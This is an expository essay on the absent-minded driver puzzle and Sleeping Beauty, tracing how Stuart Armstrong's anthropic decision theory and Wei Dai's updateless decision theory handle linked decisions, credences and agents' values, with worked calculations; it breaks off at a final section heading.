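# The absent-minded driver in Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

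## The driver's problem and its likeness to Sleeping Beauty

The absent-minded driver is a puzzle in decision theory about someone who must choose at an intersection without knowing whether it is the first or the second. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced it in 1997 as a case of imperfect recall, in which a decision-maker loses information he once had. Philosophers later took it up as a problem about self-locating belief: belief about where or when one is in a world, as opposed to which world is real. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, counts the driver among the relatives of a better-known puzzle, Sleeping Beauty. He proposes a rule for such problems under which an agent chooses as if controlling all linked decisions at once, without any probability of being at one intersection or the other. ("Anthropic" reasoning is reasoning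 from the fact of one's own existence or position.)

### The best plan

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man sitting in a bar, planning his late-night drive home. He needs to take the second exit off the highway. The first leads into a disastrous area, and if he drives past both he will have to sleep at a motel. When he reaches an exit, he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, because he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. He knows this as he plans, and he has no way of leaving himself a note.

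Since the intersections look alike, the driver has to follow the same rule at both. Always exiting puts him in the disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. Always continuing takes him to the motel, for a payoff of 1. Neither rule can get him home, because he would have to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second.

He can do better by leaving the matter to chance at each intersection, with a fresh toss of a weighted coin every time. Let p be the continuing probability, the probability with which he goes straight on at an intersection. A trip can then end in three places:

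| Destination | What the driver does | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area | Exits at the first intersection | 1 − p | 0 |
| Home | Continues once, then exits | p(1 − p) | 4 |
| Motel | Continues twice | p² | 1 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding gives an expected payoff of

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the expected payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3. This is the planning optimum, the value of p that looks best before the trip begins. Tossing a fair coin (p = 1/2) does nearly as well, with an expected payoff of 5/4.

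The driver can gain from randomising only if he tosses a coin at each intersection he reaches. If he flipped a single coin in the bar to decide between always exiting and always continuing, his expected payoff would be an average of 0 and 1, which is never more than the 1 he gets by always continuing. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising afresh at each choice can beat every fixed rule only if the decision-maker may face two choices on one path that he can't tell apart, a feature they call absentmindedness.

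### Second thoughts at the intersection

The problem arises once the driver is on the highway, even without coins. Suppose he has resolved always to continue. Every such trip passes through both intersections, so on reaching one he gives credence 1/2 to its being the first. Exiting now seems to be worth 2 (half of 0 plus half of 4), while continuing is worth 1, so he wants to exit. But if he is the kind of driver who exits, he would have left the highway at the first intersection, so this must be the first, and exiting would be worth 0. That gives him a reason to continue, which brings back the original argument for exiting.

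With coins the conflict is easier to pin down. The driver has planned on p = 2/3 and arrives at an intersection. Over many trips he would reach the first intersection every time and the second on two trips in three. The odds are therefore 3 to 2, and he gives credence 3/5 to being at the first. Now he reconsiders, holding that credence fixed and choosing a new p for this turn and any later one. If he is at the first intersection, the whole trip is still ahead and p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, only one choice remains, worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Weighting the two cases by his credence gives

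(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p) = (8 + 6p − 9p²)/5.

The maximum is at p = 1/3. A footnote in Schwarz's *The Absentminded Driver* (2008) gives the values as 9/5 for the new choice and 8/5 for keeping p = 2/3. The driver had planned to exit with probability 1/3 but now wants to raise that to 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein give a general formula for the driver's preferred p. If his credence in being at the first intersection is α, he prefers p = (7α − 3)/(6α), or zero where that is negative. At α = 3/5 this is 1/3. It equals the planned 2/3 only at α = 1, so the driver still prefers his original plan only if he is sure that he has not yet passed an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein find such a belief unreasonable in someone who usually drives straight on.

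Later accounts sometimes misstate the size of the shift. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, describe the driver as tempted to leave the highway with probability 1. In the original calculation, exiting for certain is worth 8/5, the same as keeping to the plan, and continuing with probability 1/3 is worth more than either.

The driver has no ordinary reason to change his plan. His preferences are the same as they were in the bar, and he learns nothing new by reaching an intersection, because he knew for certain that he would. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles that both look sound. One is to keep to a good plan unless one's preferences change or one learns something new. The other is to maximise expected payoff at every moment, given what one then believes.

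Acting on the second thoughts would cost him money. Piccione and Rubinstein do not work out the figure, but by the planning formula, a driver who used p = 1/3 at both intersections would average 1, the same as if he never exited. Part of the reason is that the credence of 3/5 fits only a driver who continues two times in three. One who continues one time in three should put 3/4 on being at the first intersection. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, works out what happens if the driver's credence has to match what he actually does. A driver who believes he continues with probability q will prefer a new probability of (4 − 3q)/6, and the two are equal only at 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein reach the same result and call this strategy time consistent, because a driver who follows it does not want to change it on the road. It pays about 1.19 on average, less than the planning optimum.

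The value of 8/5 is also odd. The driver at the intersection thinks his original plan is worth that much, but in the bar he thought the same plan was worth 4/3. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) credit Grove and Halpern with noticing this. An offer of 4/3 to abandon the trip would seem fair to the driver in the bar, but he would refuse it at the first intersection he came to. His valuation rises because of how he forms his credence. A trip that gets past the first intersection counts twice, since it contains two moments at which he might now be, and those are the trips that end at home or at the motel.

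### Sleeping Beauty

People also disagree about whether to count this way in the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the version that *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) made famous, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

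Halfers answer 1/2. They argue that Beauty already knew the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing new about the toss when she wakes, and her credence should not change.

Thirders answer 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads, and Beauty cannot tell her current waking from the others. Elga, who defends this answer, adds that if Beauty learned it was Monday, she should give heads a credence of 1/2, since the researchers could just as well toss the coin that night. This news would raise her credence in heads to 1/2, he argues, so it must have been lower before.

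The halfer and thirder credences each come from applying a general rule to Beauty's case, with each waking counted as an observer. The halfer rule, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), divides the ordinary probability of each world among the observers in that world. The thirder rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA), is to reason as if one were drawn at random from all possible observers.

The Sleeping Beauty problem also appears in the paper that introduced the absent-minded driver. Elga notes that it is Example 5 in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper, where they describe two ways of forming beliefs and decline to choose between them. The rule they adopt for their own analysis, which they call consistency, gives each of Beauty's three possible wakings a probability of 1/3. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) identifies this rule as the source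 of generalised thirding. Piccione and Rubinstein's alternative, Z-consistency, gives 1/2 to the heads waking and 1/4 to each of the tails wakings, as a halfer would.

They do raise one difficulty for the alternative. In Beauty's terms, suppose someone offers her a bet at every waking that pays $1.10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. With a credence of 1/2, she accepts because the bet looks slightly favourable. But she accepts once if the coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails, so over the whole experiment she is equally likely to gain $1.10 or lose $2.

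The driver's credence of 3/5 in being at the first intersection is the thirder's answer. For a halfer with the same plan, one trip in three includes only the first intersection and two in three include both. He splits the 2/3 evenly between the two intersections and adds half of it to the 1/3, which gives a credence of 2/3 in being at the first. He would still want to depart from the plan if the rest of the calculation stayed the same. Piccione and Rubinstein remark that the paradox survives under either rule, and although they do not compute this case, their formula puts the halfer's preferred p at 5/12.

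### Does choosing here settle the other turn?

Even a driver who is sure of his credence cannot decide what to do until he knows whether choosing p at this intersection also settles p at the other. The two main schools of decision theory disagree about that.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one judges an act by what one should expect given that one does it. The driver's answer is then yes, because the same reasoning is available to him at the other intersection, so choosing a given p here is excellent evidence that he chooses it there. He should therefore compare values of p as though each applied to both intersections.

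Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes, holding fixed whatever it does not cause. The driver's choice at one intersection apparently does not affect his choice at the other. A driver at the second intersection cannot change what he did at the first. A driver at the first will forget his choice before he reaches the second, and Schwarz doubts that it would cause him to choose the same way there. So under CDT he should take some value of p at the other intersection as given and ask what is best at this one. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue along these lines that there is no paradox.

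The calculation that produced p = 1/3 follows neither theory consistently. The driver applies his new p at any later turn, as an evidential theorist would, but keeps his credence at 3/5, as if his new choice were no evidence about what he did at an earlier one. Piccione and Rubinstein accept that their result depends on the driver controlling his later turns. In their reply, they defend this assumption as one of several reasonable readings, and ask why a driver should think that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

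Puzzles that separate these two theories often need a being who predicts the agent's choices, but Yudkowsky points out that the driver's poor memory is enough to link the two decisions here.

Beauty faces the same question when she has to make a decision. Armstrong supposes that at each waking someone offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She can be nearly certain that she would make the same decision at any other waking. If she is a causal decision theorist, she ignores the other purchase because her current decision does not cause it, whereas an evidential decision theorist counts it. The price she will pay therefore depends on her decision theory as well as on whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

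### What the two puzzles visibly share

Both puzzles depend on forgetting. The driver has forgotten the first intersection by the time he reaches the second, and the drug erases Beauty's memory of Monday before Tuesday. Each may therefore face the same choice twice without knowing which occasion it is. Learning more about the world would not always remove this doubt. A driver who is certain to go straight at both intersections knows his entire route but still does not know which one he is at. Beauty could learn that the coin landed tails and still not know the day.

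Several authors treat the puzzles together for these reasons. Baratgin and Walliser (2010), in *Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver*, put both in one formal framework and conclude that the driver's case supports Elga's answer of 1/3. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, describes the driver's puzzle as a version of Sleeping Beauty combined with an unstable decision problem. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) presents both as popular examples of imperfect recall and remarks that Sleeping Beauty is more a puzzle about probability than a decision problem.

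## How Armstrong links the two turns

Armstrong worked out the driver's case in two posts on the forum Less Wrong in September 2009, two years before his paper on anthropic decision theory. He wanted to show that a driver reasoning at an intersection can reach the same answer as he did in the bar, provided he accounts for making the same decision at the other turn. Armstrong gave each turn its own share of the payoff in these posts. By 2011 he had dropped the shares and kept only the link between the turns.

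### Sharing the credit for a payoff

In the first post, Armstrong asks how someone should reason in a group of N people who are all certain to make the same decision. He answers that each should act as if they had a 1/N chance of deciding for everyone and otherwise had no say. He treats the driver as a group of two driver-stages, one at each intersection.

Suppose the driver continues with probability p at both. A thirder then gives credence 1/(1 + p) to being at the first intersection and p/(1 + p) to being at the second. The rest of the trip is worth 4p − 3p² from the first and 4 − 3p from the second, so the average is

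[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)]/(1 + p) = 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p).

Armstrong does not say where this expression is highest, but its maximum is at about p = 0.53, well below the planning optimum. To correct it, he first argues that someone deciding for both driver-stages would gain 1 + p times as much, because the first stage certainly exists and the second exists with probability p. He then divides by two, the number of members in the group, to get 4p − 3p², which is highest at the planning optimum of p = 2/3.

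Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had recently proposed his own decision theory on the forum, asked why the group has two members when the second driver-stage may never exist. Armstrong replied that the driver has some chance of being either one, and admitted that this was not fully rigorous. Dai also asked whether Armstrong could state the principle precisely enough for anyone to apply it mechanically.

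In the second post, *Correlated decision making* (2009), Armstrong divides the credit for a payoff equally among the N linked decisions it requires, so each gets 1/N. He then multiplies each decision's credit by the probability that someone gets to make that decision, and adds up the results.

Armstrong writes x for the payoff from exiting at the first intersection, y for exiting at the second and z for driving straight through. Exiting at the first intersection takes one decision, so the first driver-stage gets full credit for x. The other two outcomes take two decisions, so each stage gets half:

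- First driver-stage: (1 − p)x + [p(1 − p)y + p²z]/2
- Second driver-stage: [(1 − p)y + pz]/2

The first driver-stage exists with certainty and the second with probability p. Multiplying the second line by p gives [p(1 − p)y + p²z]/2, which is the half missing from the first line. The total is

(1 − p)x + p(1 − p)y + p²z,

the planning formula for any three payoffs. With the usual payoffs of 0, 4 and 1, each driver-stage contributes (4p − 3p²)/2. At p = 2/3 that is 2/3 each, which makes up the 4/3 that the driver expected in the bar.

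Armstrong does not ask how much the halving affects the best p. With the usual payoffs, it has no effect. Exiting at the first intersection is worth 0, so giving both driver-stages full credit would double the total and leave the best p unchanged. The maximum moved to 0.53 because of the division by 1 + p, which turns the weights 1 and p into credences. The halving matters when the first exit is worth something. If the disastrous area were worth 1 instead of 0, the planning optimum would be 1/2, but giving both stages full credit would count the other two destinations twice and suggest 7/12.

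### Dai's objection and updateless decision theory

Dai replied that the equal shares were arbitrary. One could give the first driver-stage all the credit for a joint payoff, which would make its contribution the whole planning formula and the second stage's zero. Or one could give the second stage all the credit, which would leave the first with only (1 − p)x. The total is the same for any shares that add up to 1, so there is no reason in the driver's problem to prefer an even split.

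Dai also pointed out that the weights 1 and p do not add up to 1, so they cannot be the driver's probabilities of being at the two intersections. Many people feel that a driver at an intersection should use such probabilities to decide what to do. Dai noted that Armstrong's method never computes them, although it appeared to fit that feeling. He concluded that framing the method in terms of contribution and responsibility added complexity without apparent benefit, and asked what advantage this had over his own theory.

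That theory is updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses the policy that looks best from the prior standpoint and follows it whatever it observes. In Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent is a program with access to its own source code and to a string of data holding all its memories and perceptions. To choose an output, it considers what would happen in all the possible worlds if it gave a certain output for that data. It does not use the data to revise its probabilities for those worlds.

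Dai applied this to the driver in September 2009. He wrote the trip as a short program that calls the driver's decision procedure at each intersection with a separate random string. The average payoff over all possible pairs of strings is highest if the procedure exits on a third of the strings, which is also the planning optimum. Dai acknowledged that the theory doesn't use the probability of being at the first intersection, and that many people would find it unsatisfying for that reason.

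Armstrong conceded most of Dai's objection. He said he had already noticed that other ways of dividing the credit give the same result, and had picked the simplest. He defended the total as a sum of two expected utilities, one from each driver-stage. But he wrote that if UDT gave the same answers, his approach had no advantage, although some people might find it easier to think about. Dai's objection shows that the shares offer no independent support for the answer of 2/3, since any shares that add up to 1 will reproduce the planning formula, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong. In early 2011 Armstrong announced on the forum that he had "come full circle" and that UDT already contained the theory of anthropic reasoning he had been looking for.

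### The rule and what counts as a link

The paper came out later in 2011 as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Armstrong says in his announcement, *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"*, that he based it on his forum posts. Under the paper's rule, an agent first finds all the decisions linked with its own, then maximises expected utility as if it controlled all of them at once. It uses the non-anthropic probability of each world, which is the probability an outsider would assign without reasoning from their own existence. This rule is anthropic decision theory (ADT), which Armstrong describes as the anthropic version of UDT.

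The rule depends on what counts as a link. Armstrong called the decisions "correlated" in the October 2011 version of the paper and changed this to "linked" in November. Decisions can match without being linked in his sense. Two strangers may both carry umbrellas because it is raining, but if one decided not to, the other still would.

To avoid arguing about causes, Armstrong treats the agents in the November version as deterministic programs. A program with access to its own source code can include an instruction, which he calls module M, to assume that any identical program will give the same output on the same input, and to decide on that basis. The assumption is safe because it is true of identical deterministic programs. He then calls two decisions linked if both agents can prove that the decisions will be the same, even after taking the link into account.

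The last condition rules out a one-sided link. Suppose two programs are identical except that only the first contains module M. If the first program ignored this difference, it could conclude that both will decide alike. But once it acts on that conclusion, it is reasoning in a way the second does not, so the conclusion may be false. If both contain the module, both can act on the conclusion and it stays true.

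In the 2017 version, Armstrong extends the idea to agents who are not identical. A linking is now any restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, and it is self-confirming if it comes true when both agents believe it. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking.

Armstrong gives the example of two Beauties who each have an independent 50% chance of valuing the £1 coupon at 5 pence more than its face value. At prices below £2/3 or above about 72 pence, if they assume they will decide alike, they do. At prices in between, they decide alike only if they don't assume it, in which case neither buys. An observer could predict this match, but the Beauties cannot use the prediction when deciding.

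When the agents are identical and want the same thing, Armstrong can get the same choices from the simpler principle that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its later self will not remember the commitment or will have different preferences. On Sunday, Beauty can commit herself for both Monday and Tuesday, but on Monday she cannot commit herself for Tuesday. Armstrong does not apply this principle to the driver, whose position is much the same. In the bar, the driver can commit himself to p = 2/3 at both intersections because he will remember the plan. At the first intersection, he cannot make a new commitment for the second because he will have forgotten it by then.

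For agents with no earlier self who could have made a commitment, Armstrong adds the principle that the history of a problem should not affect the choice. By that principle, a driver who finds himself on the highway with no memory of the bar should choose the same p as one who planned the trip.

The commitment principle comes close to assuming what Piccione and Rubinstein questioned, that the driver should keep to his plan once he is on the road. Armstrong defends the principle partly by arguing that others can exploit an agent whose preferences change predictably. The driver is such an agent because he would sell the payoff of his trip for 4/3 in the bar and buy it back for more at the first intersection.

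### Applying the rule to the driver

Armstrong's paper mentions the driver but doesn't calculate his choice, which follows from the rule. The driver has the same information at both intersections and reasons about it in the same way, so he can be sure he will choose the same p at each. He therefore evaluates p as if he were setting it for both. An outsider who knew p would give the three possible trips the same probabilities as the driver did in the bar. The expected payoff is again 4p − 3p², so the driver chooses p = 2/3.

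The driver may still have a credence about where he is, but he does not use it to decide, so the thirder's 3/5 and the halfer's 2/3 lead to the same choice. The change to p = 1/3 no longer tempts him, because he has to imagine making it at both intersections, which gives an expected payoff of only 1.

The probabilities the outsider assigns to the three trips depend on the p the driver chooses, whereas in Beauty's case heads and tails each have probability 1/2 whatever she decides. The trip probabilities are still non-anthropic, because the outsider calculates them without asking which intersection the driver is at.

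The link also meets the 2017 definition. If the driver believes at both intersections that he will choose the same p, he chooses 2/3 at both and the belief is true. He might prefer to believe that he will make opposite choices, since continuing at the first intersection and exiting at the second would get him home every time, for a payoff of 4. But he couldn't tell which choice to make at which intersection. He would reason from that belief in the same way at both and make the same choice, so the belief would be false.

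The driver uses the same probability at both intersections, but he has to toss separately at each. A single toss for both turns, like the coin flipped in the bar, could never get him home. Armstrong allows for this in a footnote about Beauty, where he says that both copies could accept a gamble with a certain probability, but would name the same probability.

The argument from identical programs needs some care, because deterministic programs that receive the same input at both intersections and return "continue" or "exit" will never get the driver home. They can do so if they return a value of p and a separate random draw decides the turn at each intersection. In Dai's version, the program achieves the same result by receiving a different random string each time. The two inputs then differ, but the rule for responding to them is the same.

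All this assumes that the driver is certain of the link. In 2009 Armstrong also considered imperfect links, using Newcomb's problem, in which a being predicts whether someone will take one box or two and fills one of them accordingly. If the prediction is right with probability q, *Correlated decision making* splits the problem into a case where the choice and the prediction match, with weight q, and a case where they are opposite, with weight 1 − q. In the 2017 paper Armstrong postpones discussing links that are likely but not certain, because it is difficult to divide gains between agents who want different things. The driver would not have that difficulty, since he wants the same payoff at both intersections.

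### Traffic lights

A reader of the first post, Silas Barta, asked what would happen if the driver had some evidence about where he was. In reply, *Correlated decision making* adds a traffic light to each intersection. The light is green half the time at the first intersection and two-thirds of the time at the second. The driver can now choose one probability of continuing when the light is red, r, and another when it is green, g.

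At the first intersection he continues with probability (r + g)/2. If he gets to the second, the light is red a third of the time and green two-thirds of the time, so the rest of the trip is worth

D = [(1 − r)y + rz]/3 + 2[(1 − g)y + gz]/3.

Armstrong gives the expected payoff of the whole trip as (2 − r − g)x/2 + (r + g)D/2 and does not look for the best r and g. With the usual payoffs of 0, 4 and 1, D comes to 4 − r − 2g, and the expected payoff is

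(r + g)(4 − r − 2g)/2.

If the driver ignores the lights and sets r = g = p, his expected payoff is again 4p − 3p². If he uses them, he does best by always continuing on red (r = 1) and continuing a quarter of the time on green (g = 1/4). This raises his expected payoff from 4/3 to 25/16, or about 1.56, and he gets home on 5 trips in 16, up from 2 in 9.

The lights help because red is more common at the first intersection, where the driver should continue, and green is more common at the second, where he should exit. He needs to know how often each colour appears at each intersection, but he does not need a credence about which one he has reached. Such a credence could even mislead him. On seeing a green light, a thirder following the best policy would put 6/11 on being at the first intersection, where exiting gains him nothing. Yet that policy has him exit three times in four when the light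 is green.

Armstrong makes two errors when he divides the credit in this case, but they cancel, so his total is right. He says that the second driver-stage exists with probability r + g, which would be 5/4 under the best policy. The correct figure is (r + g)/2. He also gives that stage's expected return as D/4, but half the credit for D would be D/2.

The 2011 rule and UDT also treat the lights differently. The 2011 definition links the driver's decisions on red at the two intersections, but it doesn't link them with his decisions on green, because the decisions on red and green can differ. Under UDT he chooses r and g together, as one policy. Both approaches give the same result here, because r = 1 is best given g = 1/4, g = 1/4 is best given r = 1, and no other pair is stable in this way. Other problems could have several stable pairs, and a driver who linked only matching colours might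 settle on one of the worse ones. The 2017 definition makes it possible to avoid this, because a linking can be any restriction on joint decisions, including one that ties his decisions on red and green together.

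## Whether the driver and Sleeping Beauty are the same problem

In the November 2011 version of his paper, Armstrong lists the driver alongside Sleeping Beauty and several other problems and says that they "are actually the same one", differing only in how selfless the agents are. In the 2017 version, he makes the milder claim that the problems are "variants of each other" and differ in the agents' "level of mutual altruism". He gives no separate argument for the driver in either version, so the case for including the driver has to come from what he shows about the other problems.

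One of these is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's incubator, in which a machine creates one person if a coin lands heads and two people, in identical rooms, if it lands tails. Another is Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, in which physicists are undecided between a universe with a trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion trillion. The philosopher, reasoning by SIA, is almost certain of the larger universe before anyone has run an experiment. Armstrong suggests that people usually imagine this philosopher as selfish and Beauty as selfless, which may be why their intuitions about the two cases differ.

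### What Beauty will pay

Armstrong's main evidence is Beauty's coupon, which pays £1 on tails. If she buys it for £x at every waking, she loses £x on heads. On tails she buys twice and makes £(1 − x) each time.

If she adds up the gains of all her wakings, her expected gain is

½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so she will pay up to £2/3. If she averages the gains over the wakings in each world, the two purchases on tails count as one:

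½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x.

She will then pay only up to £1/2. She uses the same non-anthropic probability of 1/2 for tails in both calculations.

In *Anthropic decision theory I* (2011), Armstrong describes the kinds of agent who would count in these ways. A total utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare, and an average utilitarian divides that sum by the number of people. A selfless agent cares about some state of the world, such as the survival of the rainforests, rather than anyone's welfare. She too will pay up to £2/3, because money from both purchases goes to the cause.

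These are also the prices that a thirder and a halfer would pay if each considered only the present purchase. Beauty's values can therefore explain the prices that others explain by her credence. For example, the bet of $1.10 against $1 that Piccione and Rubinstein describe counts against the halfer only if she adds up her two losses on tails. If she averages them, she expects to gain five cents.

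Observers could not infer Beauty's credence from her purchases because, as Armstrong notes, an evidential halfer generally makes the same decisions as a causal thirder. Here both would pay up to £2/3, the halfer because she counts two purchases if the coin lands tails, and the thirder because she gives tails a credence of 2/3.

### Selfish agents

Two identical agents can want different things if their preferences contain a word like "my". Armstrong's example is a pair of nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Selfish Beauties also want different things, since each wants the gains for herself. Armstrong says it is not obvious that Beauty would give up a chocolate on Monday to have three on Tuesday, after the drug has erased her memory.

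In 2011 Armstrong classes selfish agents with average utilitarians. On tails, a selfish Beauty counts only her own profit of £(1 − x), not the profit from the other waking, so she pays up to £1/2. Likewise, a selfish presumptuous philosopher accepts only even odds on the larger universe, whereas a total utilitarian one accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one, because that many times more philosophers win the bet if the universe is large.

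Armstrong also describes the selfish Beauty as an equal mixture of a selfless Beauty and a "Sleeping Anti-Beauty", whose two copies on tails hate each other. Each Anti-Beauty copy's profit cancels the other's, so tails is worth nothing to her and she won't pay anything for the coupon. The mixture gives the right price because the average of 2(1 − x) and 0 is 1 − x, which is what tails is worth to the selfish Beauty.

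By 2017 Armstrong no longer thinks that selfishness is clearly defined, and he splits it into two kinds that lead to different decisions. The incubator shows the difference. A psychologically selfish agent identifies with whoever has her mental features, so if the coin lands heads, the one person in existence is her. She pays up to £1/2. A physically selfish agent cares about one particular body. If the coin lands heads, there is an even chance that the machine creates the other body instead, and then she has nothing to lose. Her expected gain is

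¼(−x) + ¼(0) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − ¾x,

and she pays up to £2/3, like a total utilitarian.

### Adding and averaging for the driver

If the driver's problem differs from Beauty's only in selflessness, it should be possible to vary the driver's values in the same way as Beauty's. Armstrong does not try this, and the calculations for the driver below are not his.

Suppose each driver-stage receives the payoff of the trip it belongs to. Averaging these payoffs over the stages in each trip gives the planning formula. Adding them instead gives both stages full credit, rather than the half shares in Armstrong's 2009 method. With the usual payoffs, the average and the sum are both highest at p = 2/3.

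If the disastrous area is worth 1, so that the payoffs are 1, 4 and 1, the two come apart:

- Averaging: (1 − p) + 4p(1 − p) + p² = 1 + 3p − 3p², which is highest at p = 1/2.
- Adding: (1 − p) + 2[4p(1 − p) + p²] = 1 + 7p − 6p², which is highest at p = 7/12.

The adder continues more often because continuing creates a second driver-stage to receive the payoff. So Armstrong is right that the agents' values can change the answer in the driver's problem as well as in Beauty's. The change is small here, since a driver who continues with probability 7/12 averages about 1.73 per trip, compared with 1.75 for one who continues with probability 1/2.

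The difference between the averaging and adding drivers can be much larger. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change what an ordinary expected-utility maximiser does, and the averaging driver keeps to p = 2/3 whether the payoffs are 0, 4 and 1 or 4, 8 and 5. The adding driver moves from 2/3 to 1. With the higher payoffs he always drives on to the motel and gives up any chance of getting home, because he counts the motel's payoff of 5 once for each of two driver-stages, and the total of 10 is more than he expects from any other p.

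This does not happen to Beauty. If she received an extra £1 at every waking, an adder would still pay up to £2/3 for the coupon, because she would get the same number of extra pounds whether she bought it or not.

In a comment on *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities* (dadadarren 2021), a reader called JBlack distinguishes a payoff averaged over decision points from one averaged over trips. The average over decision points is the sum of the payoffs of all the driver-stages divided by their expected number, 1 + p. Armstrong's first post of 2009 contained this expression before he corrected it. For Beauty the expected number of wakings is always 1.5, so dividing by it cannot change her price.

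| How the agent counts | Beauty's highest price | Driver's best p, payoffs 0, 4, 1 | Driver's best p, payoffs 1, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each world or trip | £1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Sum over wakings or driver-stages | £2/3 | 2/3 | 7/12 |
| Average over all decision points | £2/3 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The usual driver does not obviously belong in any of these rows. He gets home once, and passing two intersections on the way does not make the night at home worth more. If he is selfless in Armstrong's sense, and the payoffs measure what the trip does for some cause, his p is again the planning optimum, which is 1/2 with payoffs of 1, 4 and 1. This is the averager's answer. But a Beauty with the same selfless values pays £2/3, the adder's price, because each of her purchases makes its own profit, while the driver's decisions together produce one payoff.

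Selfishness is even harder to apply to the driver. Armstrong's selfish agent does not care about versions of herself that exist after she loses her memory. At the first intersection, a driver who was selfish in this sense would not care whether he ended up at home or at the motel, because he will have forgotten the intersection before he reaches either.

### Differences that values do not capture

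In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a coin toss determines how many times Beauty will have to choose. The driver's own choice determines this in his problem, since he reaches the second intersection only if he continues at the first. Milano and Perea point out that this violates standard decision theory's assumption that an agent's act does not influence which state of the world is real. They also object that being at the first intersection and being at the second are not mutually exclusive before the trip, because he cannot reach the second without passing the first. The same is true of Beauty's wakings, since she cannot wake on Tuesday without having woken on Monday. But what she does with a coupon does not affect whether she wakes on Tuesday.

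Like Beauty, the presumptuous philosopher and the people in the incubator make choices that don't affect how many agents there are. The 2011 paper comes closest to the driver's situation in Bostrom's story of Adam and Eve, who will have trillions of trillions of descendants if they breed. Their choice, like the driver's, affects how many agents there will be. Under SSA they should be nearly certain that they will fail, because success would make them extraordinarily early humans. When Armstrong turns the story into a decision problem, however, he removes the effect of their choice on the number of agents. He fixes the chance of descendants at 50% and asks the couple to compare a coupon that pays if they have none with one that pays if they have some.

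The driver's control over the number of choices also causes the instability that Schwarz finds in the driver's puzzle, where expecting to continue makes exiting look better. Sleeping Beauty does not face this instability when offered the coupon at 60 pence, because expecting to buy it does not make it a worse purchase.

The payoffs also differ in structure. On tails, buying the coupon on Tuesday adds £(1 − x) to Beauty's total whatever she did on Monday, so the total is a sum of separate bets. The driver's payoff cannot be written as a sum of separate values for his two turns, because the effect of the second turn depends on the first. Continuing at the second intersection instead of exiting lowers his payoff by 3 if he continued at the first, but makes no difference if he would have exited there.

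That is why he gains by randomising and Beauty does not. If she buys the coupon with probability q at each waking, her expected gain is q(1 − 3x/2) when she adds the gains from her wakings and q(½ − x) when she averages them. Both are straight lines in q, and her expected gain would remain linear under any other degree of altruism between her wakings. She therefore does best by always buying or never buying, except at the price where she is indifferent. The driver's expected payoff, 4p − 3p², is a curve that peaks at a value of p between 0 and 1.

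A different offer would give Beauty a reason to randomise. Say she wins £1 if the coin lands tails and she says yes at exactly one of her two wakings. Always saying yes and always saying no both win nothing. If she says yes with probability q each time, her expected gain is ½ × 2q(1 − q), or q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of 25 pence at q = 1/2. She needs a fresh random draw at each waking, as the driver does at each intersection. Her memory loss makes it possible to gain from randomising, but randomising doesn't help her with the coupon.

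In one case in Armstrong's 2011 paper, Beauty's copies vote on a policy that goes ahead only if they are unanimous, so joint payoffs are not unique to the driver problem. But replacing the coupon with a vote or with the offer above changes what Beauty's choices bring about, not how much she cares about her other wakings.

### One method for both puzzles

Armstrong has a good reply to all this, although he does not make it himself. His rule does not require a coin to fix the number of agents or the payoff to be a sum. The non-anthropic probabilities of the three trips account for the driver's influence on whether he reaches the second intersection, the value of each destination accounts for the joint payoff, and the list of options accounts for random choice. The same rule therefore yields both the driver's expected value of 4p − 3p² and the expected value of 1 − 3x/2 for a Beauty who adds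 up the payoffs from her awakenings.

Armstrong's 2017 wording fits this reply fairly well. He says the problems are variants of each other from his paper's perspective, where what matters is how an agent should decide when others are deciding in the same way. The driver and Beauty are both in that situation, and in both cases the rule gives no answer until we know what the agents value.

The 2011 wording is harder to defend, even by Armstrong's own standard. In the 2017 paper he calls two anthropic problems identical if identical agents face identical choices, with the same consequences in utility and the same probabilities. Beauty and the incubator can meet this standard if the agents in both are total utilitarians, because the coin gives the same chances of one buyer or two and each purchase adds the same utility. The driver and Beauty do not meet it at any level of altruism, because only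 his choice changes the probability of a second decision. A single method can still cover both problems, much as ordinary expected utility theory covers both insurance and roulette.

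## How other treatments reach the same answer or a different one

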